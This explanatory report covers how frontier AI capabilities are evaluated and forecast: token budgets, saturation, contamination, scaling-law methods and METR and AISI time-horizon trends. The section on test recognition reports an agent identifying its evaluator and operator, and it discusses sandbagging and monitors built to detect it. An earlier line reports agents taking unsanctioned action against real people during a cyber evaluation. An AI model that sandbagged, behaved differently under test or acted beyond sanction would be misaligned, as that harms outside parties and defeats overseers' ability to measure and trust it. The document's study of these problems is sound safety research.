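By mid-2026, the token budget used in a test could greatly change what a model appeared able to do. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates the length of cyber task, in human working time, that the best models complete 80 per cent of the time. The estimate was about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task, and about 14 hours with 50 million. No model completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. Small budgets run out first on the longest tasks, which are often the most important for estimating danger.

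How much a larger token budget improves scores depends on the benchmark. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks with much larger budgets than usual. Going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised the average score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by about 12 percentage points, while going from 16,000 to 10 million raised it by only 0.3 points on HealthBench, a medical test. On AISI's capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models tested were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens, so even those scores understate what the models could do.

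According to AISI, extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work, by running code or trying out an attack. Feedback from the tester also matters. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, the larger budget added 15.5 points when McFadyen and colleagues told the models whether each answer was right, and 8.3 when they did not. The cyber tests all included this feedback. That seems reasonable because an attacker usually learns whether a break-in worked, but a similar test in biology could overstate what a model can do in practice, because its user would have no quick way to tell good advice from bad.

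AISI often cannot fine-tune the models it tests, which is another reason to treat its results as underestimates. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and keep fine-tuning it after release, and the developer cannot take the model back.

Evaluators could reduce this error by publishing scores across a range of budgets instead of one. AISI is also looking for ways to predict the results of large-budget runs from small-budget ones, and to find the smallest budget beyond which a model stops solving new tasks. Elicitation research has to include security, because realistic tests give models powerful tools. In 2026, AISI disclosed that agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations".

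### When models outgrow a test

A test is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer show which is better. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index warned that tests "intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months", according to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026).

This happened to AISI's set of narrow cyber tasks. By May 2026, Mythos Preview was solving all six tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of the six, and on the sixth once AISI removed the limit. Without the limit, the models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate how long a task they could handle. AISI kept the limit partly so that it could still calculate this, although the limit meant understating what the models could do.

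Saturation can also make unequal models look equal. The research group Epoch AI notes that some sceptics doubted the importance of Mythos Preview because GPT-5.5 performed about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks. When two models both score near the maximum, similar scores are only weak evidence that they are equally capable.

Harder tests solve the problem only for a while, as Zero Energy shows. Evaluators need tasks well beyond today's models, preferably with intermediate steps to score, before models reach the maximum score on current tests. Collecting human baselines slows this work. AISI has only a few for its six longest tasks, since each requires an expert to work for a day or more. Evaluators could build long tasks faster if researchers found ways to judge a task's difficulty that need less expert time, and checked them against a smaller number of timed experts.

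### Questions that models have seen before

A model's training text may include published test questions and their answers, so a model can appear to have worked out an answer that it remembered. This is called contamination, and a small amount can distort a score considerably. For example, a model that can solve 40 per cent of problems of a certain kind will score 52 per cent if it has memorised the answers to a fifth of the test.

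AISI privately wrote more than 280 questions each for biology and chemistry. OpenAI has gone further with Bio-Probe, a test in which a model predicts whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. According to OpenAI's description, quoted in Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the company collected 21 results from seven academics who ran the experiments in 2025 or 2026 and had not yet shared the results publicly. A model cannot have read these results, but there are only 21, and later models could train on them once the academics publish.

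Keeping test questions private prevents outsiders from checking whether they are fair or correct. It also does not stop an agent with internet access from looking for answers during the test. Researchers could estimate contamination by writing new questions of the same difficulty as the old ones and comparing a model's scores on the two sets. A government could pay for a steady supply of new questions and let independent experts inspect them under confidentiality agreements.

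### Whether a test measures the right skill

A test has construct validity if it measures the skill that its name suggests. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) proposes reading AI evaluations the way scientists read experiments, by asking what the researchers measured and which claims those measurements support.

AISI's cyber range "Cooling Tower" simulates an attack on operational technology, the computers that control industrial equipment. Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April 2026, but it got stuck in the ordinary IT sections of the range, so the result revealed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment. By May, a newer version of the model had completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts.

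A test can also be easier than the real task. In The Last Ones, nobody was defending the network, and the test did not penalise the model for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. AISI planned to add active defences to later ranges.

In biology, models can do much better on written tests than at helping people in a laboratory. Models had outscored experts on AISI's troubleshooting questions since mid-2024. Yet Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that models frequently gave novices incorrect advice during a 2025 laboratory trial. In AISI's internal studies, however, novices with access to a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks. The studies used different tasks, so they do not directly contradict each other, but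 a high score on clearly worded questions does not establish how useful a model would be to a novice.

Newer tests are designed to resemble real work more closely. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 tasks based on raw experimental data, because tests built on charts and images from scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of daily laboratory work. Turner (2026), in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, reviews how far biosecurity tests are from estimating real-world risk. The most useful research would give the same models both a quick test and a realistic trial, then check which test scores predict the trial results, so that evaluators know which quick tests to trust instead of guessing.

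### When a model recognises a test

Models can sometimes detect that they are being tested. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent inside one of its closed test environments had identified the institute by name and worked out the identity of one of its human operators. A model that recognises a test may behave differently than it would in ordinary use, which would make its score a poor guide to what it can do elsewhere.

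The most worrying possibility is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. Some models can do this when researchers instruct them to. For the *Trends Report*, AISI searched more than 2,700 transcripts of past tests for signs of models sandbagging without being told to. It found no model reasoning about an intention to underperform, though in a few cases models detected that they were being tested and behaved differently. This is only partly reassuring, because the search relied largely on what models wrote down, which may omit some of what affects their answers.

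AISI has also tried detecting sandbagging from a model's internal activity. This worked well on small models, but accuracy fell when a larger model performed a more complex task with tools. One difficulty is that models make more genuine mistakes on hard tasks, and a monitor may confuse these with deliberate ones. Researchers can test detection methods by setting up some models to underperform without telling the investigators which. AISI has tested ten methods this way. Repeating the exercise on the newest models, with long tasks like those in the cyber ranges, would let governments estimate how often a low score might conceal a real ability.

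## Predicting a model's abilities before it is trained

Tests of a finished model come too late to give a government much time to prepare. More lead time requires estimating a model's scores before it is trained. OpenAI did this for GPT-4, released in 2023. Besides the model's loss, the company forecast its performance on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems that a computer can check. It fitted a curve to the pass rates of smaller models and extended it to a model trained with 1,000 times as much compute. The forecast was correct. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) point out that the average across problems followed the curve smoothly even though larger models sometimes did worse on individual problems.

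OpenAI was extending a visible trend, because its smaller models already solved some of the problems. Forecasting an ability that no existing model shows is much harder.

### From compute to loss, and from loss to score

A common method splits the forecast in two, because loss is easier to predict than a test score. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, begin by training small models and fitting a curve to their loss:

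$$L(N,D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of tokens in the training text, and $E$ is the loss that would remain no matter how large $N$ and $D$ became. The researchers estimate $A$, $B$, $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $E$ from the small models. They measure loss on the test's correct answers, not on general text.

They then fit an S-shaped curve that turns loss into a score, which can be written as

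$$\text{score}(L) = b + \frac{a}{1 + e^{\,r(L - L_0)}}$$

A model with a very high loss scores $b$, the result of guessing, and a model with a very low loss scores close to $a + b$. $L_0$ is the loss at which the score is halfway between these two values, and $r$ sets how steeply the score rises as loss falls. The forecast for a large model comes from calculating its loss with the first formula and putting that loss into the second.

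A made-up example shows how errors can grow. Suppose that loss depends only on compute, that its floor is 0.5, and that each tenfold increase in compute cuts its distance from the floor by a quarter. The test has four options per question, so $b$ is 0.25 and $a$ is 0.75. The developer's best fit has $L_0 = 0.8$ and $r = 12$.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 1.30 | 25% |
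| 10²¹ | 1.10 | 27% |
| 10²² | 0.95 | 36% |
| 10²⁴ (forecast) | 0.75 | 73% |

If the large model's loss turns out 5 per cent higher than forecast, at 0.79, its score will be 65 per cent, which is about 13 per cent lower than forecast. The error is larger in the score than in the loss because the S-curve is steep at that point. At a loss of 1.10, where the curve is nearly flat, the same percentage error in the loss would change the score by less than 2 points.

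The S-curve may also be wrong. A flatter one, with $L_0 = 0.77$ and $r = 10$, fits the scores of all three small models to within a percentage point but predicts 66 per cent for the large model. If the flatter curve is correct and the loss is also 5 per cent higher than forecast, the large model will score 59 per cent, 14 points below the forecast. The small models' scores are not enough to tell which curve is right because they all lie near the bottom of both curves.

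Bhagia and colleagues tested the method by training 16 small models, with between 190 million and 1.3 billion parameters, and using them to forecast the scores of models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Training the 13-billion-parameter model took about 200 times as much compute as training the largest of the small ones. On four of eight multiple-choice tests, the forecasts for both larger models were within 2 percentage points of the actual scores, and the average error over all eight tests was about 4 points.

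On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the forecast of the 7-billion-parameter model's loss was off by 7.0 per cent. The S-curve's prediction of the score was off by 7.6 per cent even when using the true loss. Together, the two steps produced an error of 16.9 per cent in the predicted score. On CommonsenseQA, however, an error of 11.7 per cent in the loss led to an error of only 4.2 per cent in the score.

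Forecasters can partly tell in advance which tests will be hard to predict. The S-curve tended to be less accurate for the large model on tests where a small model's loss fluctuated more between the last saved copies from its training run, with a correlation of 0.82. The test's format also matters. Bhagia and colleagues counted a model as right if it gave the lowest loss to the correct answer, written out in full. They avoided asking models to pick a letter because models cannot do that reliably until they have several billion parameters.

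Krajewski and colleagues argue that forecasters should skip the loss, since two steps mean two sources of error. Their formula goes directly from compute to score:

$$-\ln Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

$Q$ is the score, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that random guessing gives 0 and a perfect score gives 1. Across 12 benchmarks, the fitted curve predicted the scores of models with up to 6.7 times as much compute as those used to fit it, with an average error of 2 percentage points. The largest error was 5.6 points, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

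Bhagia and colleagues found the opposite: when they skipped predicting the loss, their average error rose above 30 points. The two experiments differ in ways that probably matter. Krajewski and colleagues kept the ratio of training text to parameters fixed and extrapolated less than 7-fold in compute, whereas Bhagia's team varied the ratio and extrapolated much further. Krajewski's team also left out models that scored less than 5 points above guessing, so their method cannot be used until an ability is visible.

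### Learning from models that others have trained

Few organisations outside the large developers can afford to train a whole series of models. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used published models instead. These come from different developers, so the same amount of compute can produce very different abilities. The researchers dealt with this by describing each model $m$ by a short list of numbers, $S_m$, calculated from its scores on standard benchmarks:

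$$S_m \approx \theta_f \log C_m + \nu_f \qquad\qquad \ln\frac{Q_m}{1-Q_m} \approx \beta^{\top} S_m + \alpha$$

In the first relation, abilities rise linearly with the logarithm of compute within one family $f$ of similarly trained models. The constants $\theta_f$ and $\nu_f$ measure how efficiently that family turns compute into ability. The second relation, which is the same for every family, converts these abilities into a score $Q_m$ on a harder task. Three numbers, roughly representing general ability, reasoning and programming, accounted for about 97 per cent of the variation among 77 models.

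Ruan and colleagues fitted the second relation to 47 weaker models, none trained with more than 8.4 × 10²² FLOP, and tested it on 30 stronger ones. The tasks included four that Wei and colleagues had called emergent. With so many models on the graph, the apparent jumps became smooth S-curves, and the forecasts were much more accurate than forecasts from compute alone. The researchers published their formulas in May 2024. That September they tested the formulas on 20 newer models, including one with 405 billion parameters, and the predictions remained accurate.

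In another test, they predicted GPT-4's scores on two benchmarks for agents, using a curve fitted to weaker models. They needed GPT-4's own scores on simpler benchmarks to place it on the curve, so they could not have made this prediction before GPT-4 was trained. For a model that does not exist yet, a forecaster has to estimate $S_m$ from compute, which requires earlier models from the same family and assumes that the developer will train the new model in much the same way.

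The method is still useful to a government because it needs no access to a developer's internal results. It can also work with few models. When Ruan and colleagues studied the effects of prompting techniques, 12 well-chosen models gave nearly the same curves as all 47.

### Abilities that small models do not show

If every existing model is guessing, there is no rising score to extend. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found a way to get a signal from such models. Fine-tuning a model on examples of a task makes the ability appear at a higher loss, that is, in a weaker model. The more examples the researchers used, the earlier the ability appeared. They modelled the loss at which it appears as

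$$E(D) = k(\log D)^{\alpha} + C$$

where $D$ is now the number of fine-tuning examples and the other letters are constants to estimate. They then reduced $D$ to the handful of examples that a user might put in a prompt. The result is a forecast of the loss at which an ordinary model, with no special training, will start to beat guessing.

Snell and colleagues made their forecasts from saved copies of a 3-billion-parameter model and checked them against models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They counted a forecast as successful if it came within 0.1 nats, their unit for loss. On MMLU and GSM8K, they could predict the ability using models trained with about a quarter of the necessary compute. On CommonsenseQA and CoLA, which tests whether a model can judge if sentences are grammatical, they needed models trained with about half the necessary compute.

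Snell and colleagues also made a forecast that nobody has been able to check. Meta's Llama 2 models almost never solved the problems in APPS, a difficult programming benchmark, even with 70 billion parameters. The researchers estimated that a larger version, trained on the same data, would begin to solve them at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. That increase in size would lower the loss by only about 0.15 nats, so an error of 0.1 nats, which they would have counted as a success, could make a large difference to the model size at which the ability appears.

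Snell and colleagues' method predicts abilities across a fourfold increase in training compute, far less than the thousandfold increase OpenAI managed for GPT-4's coding, as they acknowledge, but their problem is harder. They also warn that fine-tuning may be less useful for predicting the abilities of agents, which have to combine many skills.

In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) leave the model unchanged and give it a solution written by an expert. A model that cannot solve a problem may still assign a high probability to the right next step once it has the steps before it. At each token, the researchers record measurements such as whether the expert's choice was among the model's top five and how uncertain the model was. They give some tokens, such as rare ones, more weight and average the results into 80 measures, which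 they call proxy metrics.

Patel and colleagues used combinations of these measures to rank 18 reasoning models on difficult benchmarks, including olympiad programming and graduate-level science. On benchmarks they had not used to choose the combination, their rankings had an average correlation of 0.81 with the true ones, compared with 0.36 for rankings based on ordinary loss. They were comparing existing models, not forecasting. In a separate experiment, they used early checkpoints to predict accuracy later in a training run, at up to 18 times the compute, with about half the error of other methods.

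Both approaches are awkward to use for dangerous abilities, because fine-tuning needs examples of the task and proxy metrics need expert solutions. To forecast whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, researchers might have to write and store the kind of instructions they want to keep from spreading.

### Success over many attempts

An attacker may need only one success out of many attempts. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, forecast the chance $P_n$ that a model solves a problem at least once in $n$ attempts:

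$$-\ln P_n(C) = E_n + \frac{B_n}{C^{\alpha_n}}$$

Every constant in the fitted curve depends on the number of attempts. With one attempt, the curve levels off below 100 per cent. By about 100 attempts, $E_n$ has fallen to practically zero, so the curve no longer levels off short of a perfect score. A forecast for single attempts could therefore badly understate what a user who keeps trying will be able to do with a larger model.

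The researchers tested the formula on mathematics problems, using Pythia, a family of open models with between 14 million and 12 billion parameters. They set aside the results of the model that used the most compute, the target, and forecast them from the results of models that used less. For 1 and 100 attempts, the forecasts were reliable only when they included a model with at least about a hundredth of the target's compute. For 10,000 attempts, they needed a model with about a thirtieth.

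The error for 1 and 100 attempts then settled at around 10 per cent of $-\ln P_n$. If the true success rate were 1 per cent, this error would put the forecast between 0.6 and 1.6 per cent. That is accurate enough to tell a rare success from a routine one, but leaves considerable doubt about how many attempts an attacker would need.

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues also tried forecasting from the probability that a model assigns to a reference solution, much as Patel's team did later. The constants in this version stayed stable even when the researchers used models with a hundred-thousandth of the target model's compute, but overall its forecasts were about as accurate as forecasts based on compute.

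### The best score that a given amount of compute can buy

Many developers fine-tune the same base model, with very different results. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) therefore estimate an upper bound on scores instead of an average. For each amount of pre-training compute, they estimate the score that 98 per cent of finished models do not exceed, and fit an S-curve through these scores. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the bound is 54 per cent on a set of very hard mathematics problems and 83 per cent on a test of following instructions.

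Researchers tested whether upper bounds on benchmark scores for a given amount of pre-training compute hold over time. They fitted the bounds to models from one period and checked them against models from the next three months. On four of six benchmarks, the share of new models under the bound was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98 per cent. On mathematics, newer models kept exceeding the bound because developers were getting better results from the same pre-training compute.

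This result is easy to overrate. Zhang and colleagues only checked models within the range of compute they had already seen, so they did not forecast what a larger model could do. Averaged over all six benchmarks, the S-curve missed its target by 2.2 percentage points, while a flat line that ignored compute missed by 3.6. And a government may care most about the 2 per cent of models above the bound. The method's practical value is in monitoring. If many new models exceed an old bound, developers have probably found a better way to train them, and forecasts based on the old models need revising.

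### Why forecasts fail

Multiple-choice tests are inexpensive and popular, but scores on them are hard to forecast. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* traces the difficulty to how a model distributes probability among the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.4. If it divides the rest evenly among three wrong options, each gets 0.2 and the model answers correctly, but if it gives 0.5 to one of them, it answers incorrectly. Predicting the probability of the correct option is therefore not enough to predict the score.

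The researchers tested how closely different measures of performance tracked compute across five families of models and twelve benchmarks. On ARC-Challenge, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90 per cent of questions. When they expressed that probability as a share of the total for all the options, only about 40 per cent of questions had a correlation that high, and scoring answers as right or wrong weakened the relationship further. The Brier score, which had smoothed out some of the jumps in earlier work, did not restore it. The errors also do not cancel out over many questions, because a shift in probability between two wrong options matters only when one of them is close in probability to the right answer.

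An obvious remedy is to forecast the wrong answers too. Bhagia and colleagues tried a loss that took account of them. It improved predictions on some tests, but on MMLU it raised the error for the smaller target model from 1.3 to 18.3 per cent. The original 1.3 per cent error shows that a multiple-choice score can be predictable in practice, even if nobody can be sure in advance that it will be.

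Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined an earlier study of 46 tasks and found that only 18 of them, or 39 per cent, improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the others, scores got worse, rose and fell, showed no trend, fluctuated too much or improved suddenly. They counted a task as predictable if its scores closely fit a simple formula that becomes a straight line after a transformation. An S-curve might fit some of the sudden improvements afterwards, but a forecaster would have had trouble knowing beforehand where to place the curve.

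Small changes to an experiment can also change the result. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell with scale in one study but improved steadily in another, which differed in details such as the number of answer choices. In another comparison, which of two training datasets looked better depended on the sample of text researchers used to measure loss. So a curve that predicts performance well for one developer's models may not do so for another's, even on the same test.

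In *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), Lourie, Cho and colleagues are more optimistic about the first step, forecasting loss. They found that even very small models, down to 4 million parameters, follow scaling laws if researchers choose the training settings carefully enough. Other researchers had concluded that such models do not. Lourie's team could not fit a reliable law when they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each model size, but when they tried 256, a law fitted to models of up to 34 million parameters accurately predicted the loss of one with 268 million.

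Beyond about that range, chance differences between experiments dominated the predictions. The team fitted the same law to several separate sets of 128 training runs. The curves agreed near the data but led to very different estimates of the loss that would remain in an enormous model. Assumptions about this remaining loss can change which design is forecast to do better. When the team compared two ways of arranging a model's layers, one appeared likely to win eventually if each design had its own remaining loss, but the other stayed ahead if both had the same one. Lourie's team recommends small experiments for choosing between designs, but concludes that such experiments have limited ability to predict results at large scale when the training data changes.

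### What the curves leave out

Developers change the data they train models on. In *Capability Salience Vector*, Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025) trained two series of models with the same architecture on different mixtures of the same sources, including web pages, code and mathematics. With equal compute, the two series scored differently on tests of common sense and reasoning. The researchers partly corrected for this by giving more weight to the tokens that best reflected the ability in question. Their typical forecasting error was around 3 percentage points, but they had to learn the weights from models whose scores they already knew.

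Post-training is a larger gap in these forecasts. Bhagia and colleagues forecast how their target models perform after only the first stage of pre-training. R1, a reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3, far outperformed it at long tasks, which shows how much can change after that stage. Zhang and colleagues include post-training in their bounds, but only the methods that developers were using at the time.

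New ways of running a model also make its abilities harder to predict. Forecasters could not have accounted for chain-of-thought prompting, for example, before someone thought of it. Once they know about a technique, they can include it in their forecasts. Ruan and colleagues used weak models to predict how much chain-of-thought prompting would help stronger ones, and Krajewski and colleagues extended their formula to repeated attempts at HumanEval, with an average error of 2.8 percentage points.

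All of these methods also need a score to predict. The studies forecast scores on examination questions, mathematics, short programming tasks and a few tests of agents. None forecast how much a model would help a novice carry out an attack, which no quick automatic test can measure. A forecaster could predict a related score instead, but would then have to establish how closely it tracks the danger.

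Developers are best placed to make a forecast. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues used Pythia, whose largest model is tiny by current standards, because it was the only public family they knew of with enough saved checkpoints, a known amount of training text for each, and a wide enough range of compute. Better-known families such as Llama 3 and Qwen 3 did not meet these conditions. A government that wants a forecast like the one for GPT-4 must either obtain the results of a developer's small training runs or ask the developer to make the forecast and put it on record before training ends.

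## Extrapolating capability trends over time

Extending a capability trend over time requires only finished models, whereas forecasts based on small training runs need data that governments rarely have. Evaluators measure each new model, plot the results against release dates and extend the line. The scale must have no ceiling, which rules out percentage scores. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, therefore measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled person.

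### How to compute a time horizon

METR first times people on a suite of tasks. The suite it used until late 2026 has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cyber security, and a program scores each answer. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the people it times are skilled professionals with about five years' relevant experience on average. About four people typically attempt each task. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person succeeds in one hour and another in four, the length is two hours.

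The model then attempts each task six times, with much the same instructions and tools. METR ignores how long the model takes, so a model with an eight-hour horizon may finish an eight-hour task far sooner. METR fits a curve to the results, giving the chance $p$ that the model completes a task of length $t$:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. The constant $\alpha$ reflects the model's ability, and $\beta$ sets how fast its odds fall as tasks get longer. Setting $p$ to 0.5 or 0.8 gives the two horizons that METR reports:

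$$H_{50} = 2^{\alpha/\beta} \qquad\qquad H_{80} = 2^{(\alpha - \ln 4)/\beta}$$

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) cites METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's first study: 59 minutes at a 50 per cent success rate and 15 minutes at 80 per cent. These imply a $\beta$ of about 0.7, so each doubling of task length halves the odds of success. On this curve, the model would complete about a third of two-hour tasks and a fifth of four-hour tasks.

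A model may consistently succeed at some tasks as long as its 50 per cent horizon and consistently fail at others. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Finally, METR plots the logarithm of the horizon against release date and fits a straight line through the best models of their day. A straight line on this graph means exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time $d$. If the trend continues, the time needed for the horizon to grow from $H_0$ to $H_1$ is

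$$T = d\,\log_2\frac{H_1}{H_0}$$

METR calculates each model's horizon without using its release date. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the exponential growth is therefore a finding from the data, not a result of how the method was built.

### METR's results

In METR's first study, Kwa and colleagues (2025) found that the 50 per cent horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that the 80 per cent horizon had grown at nearly the same rate. An exponential curve fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a finite date. METR does not fit a curve that levels off, because growth has shown no sign of slowing and small differences in the data would produce very different ceilings. The trend therefore cannot be used to estimate where growth might stop.

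Models soon approached the limit of what the suite could measure. Most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). METR added longer tasks but still warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented results from a new set of harder tasks. The best public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and the doubling time had fallen to about 3.6 months. METR had also added open-ended tasks that call for judgement, and the models did less well on these, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff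 considered none of the designs useful.

### How new models overtook a government's estimate

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses the same method to track progress in cyber security and help governments decide how to prepare. It reports the 80 per cent horizon on its narrow cyber tasks, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had cut its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, measured from when reasoning models arrived in late 2024.

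AISI then tested two new models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and both were well above the trends based on 8-month and 4.7-month doubling times. In May 2026, AISI could not tell whether they were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend. AISI had described its curve as neither a prediction nor a fixed law. Still, an official body with its own tests and early access to models had nearly halved its estimate of the doubling time within three months, and new models had exceeded the revised trend within another three.

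A planner might want to know when models will progress from managing one-hour tasks to managing forty-hour tasks, roughly a working week. The length of task they can manage would have to double about 5.3 times.

| Doubling time | Horizon after 1 year | Horizon after 2 years | Time to reach 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months (AISI, November 2025) | 2.8 hours | 8 hours | 43 months |
| 4.7 months (AISI, February 2026) | 5.9 hours | 34 hours | 25 months |
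| 3.6 months (METR, November 2026) | 10 hours | 102 hours | 19 months |

If the horizon had been one hour in November 2025, a defence programme based on the 8-month doubling time would have aimed to be ready by June 2029. The 4.7-month figure would have moved that date to December 2027, and METR's 3.6-month figure would have moved it to June 2027. METR's figure comes mostly from software tasks, so it does not estimate the same quantity as the other two. Still, the two fields have moved at similar speeds. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's earlier data for the same period as its own February estimate.

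AISI had tested how much the February estimate depended on any one model by leaving out each model in turn. The doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. In the example, that puts forty-hour tasks 22 to 27 months away. This 5-month range is much smaller than the 18 months by which the estimate had just moved. The check can show whether one past model is distorting the trend line, but not whether future models will follow it.

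### Errors in the measurements

If evaluators misjudge every model's horizon by the same factor $k$, the doubling time $d$ stays the same and the forecast date moves by $d \log_2 k$. An error in the doubling time moves the forecast date more the further ahead the forecast reaches.

Most errors in the human times appear to be of the less harmful kind. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR had no valid human time for 29 per cent of its tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated METR's results in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowing for this uncertainty and for the small number of attempts per task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but at a 3.6-month doubling time this would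 move a forecast by only about four months. ErnestScribbler could not test for one bias that might matter more. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, the recorded times would understate the length of those tasks, and the true growth would be faster than the graph shows.

Token limits can affect both the measured level of capability and its measured rate of growth. If a larger token budget made every model's time horizon four times as long, a forecast based on a 4.7-month doubling time would place any given horizon about nine months earlier. But AISI finds that recent models benefit most from extra tokens, so a fixed low limit may also make progress look slower than it is.

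The shortage of long tasks is the most serious problem, because it makes the newest models the hardest to measure. AISI has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval spans 3.6 doublings, or about 13 months of progress even at the fastest rate METR has reported. Better measurements would require many hours of expert work. Timing two people on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours, even if everyone succeeded.

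New tasks can also make the trend appear to change. The 12 hours estimated for Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and the 27 hours METR reported in November come from different sets of tasks, and the first figure could be wrong by a factor of two or more. Someone who compared them directly would get a doubling time of nearly eight months and might conclude that progress had slowed sharply. Evaluators can avoid this by running older models on the new tasks before comparing rates.

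Human time can also be an uneven measure of how hard a task is for a model. Nguyen and Fithian re-analysed METR's results for 26 models without assuming that each doubling of task length makes a task harder by the same amount. They found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were all about equally hard for the models. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside that range the relationship was close to the one METR assumes, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. But there could be another range of similarly hard tasks among longer ones that nobody has built yet, in which case a modest improvement in a model could raise its horizon from days to weeks.

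### Clean tasks and messy work

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, while most real work depends on earlier conversations, familiarity with a project and other people's opinions of the result. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee or freelance contractor could do in two hours. It also reports that models do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when automatic checks score it.

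Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure this gap using figures OpenAI and Google published on their internal AI use. At an 80 per cent success rate, the horizons implied by benchmarks were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as those in Google's. The comparison is rough because Naam converted scores on a general index into time horizons instead of using METR's measurements. If the 33-fold gap stayed constant, real work would lag behind the benchmarks by five doublings, or about 18 months at METR's latest rate. Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. Four months is a short basis for a trend, but if Naam is right, forecasters cannot use a fixed correction to convert benchmark forecasts into forecasts of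 useful work.

The lag may be shorter for some dangerous abilities than for ordinary office work. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) notes that programming and mathematics are natural targets for reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. A computer can also check the results of many hacking tasks, but not of most biology experiments, so a government should be wary of applying a doubling time measured on software tasks to biology.

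### A jump, a faster trend or noise

The result also depends on which years the trend line covers. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time on METR's tasks at about 135 days for 2025, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days over the longer run. In the forty-hour example, these doubling times give 24, 32 and 37 months. A line fitted to a shorter period reflects real changes sooner than one fitted to a longer period, but it rests on fewer models, so one unusual release can tilt it more easily.

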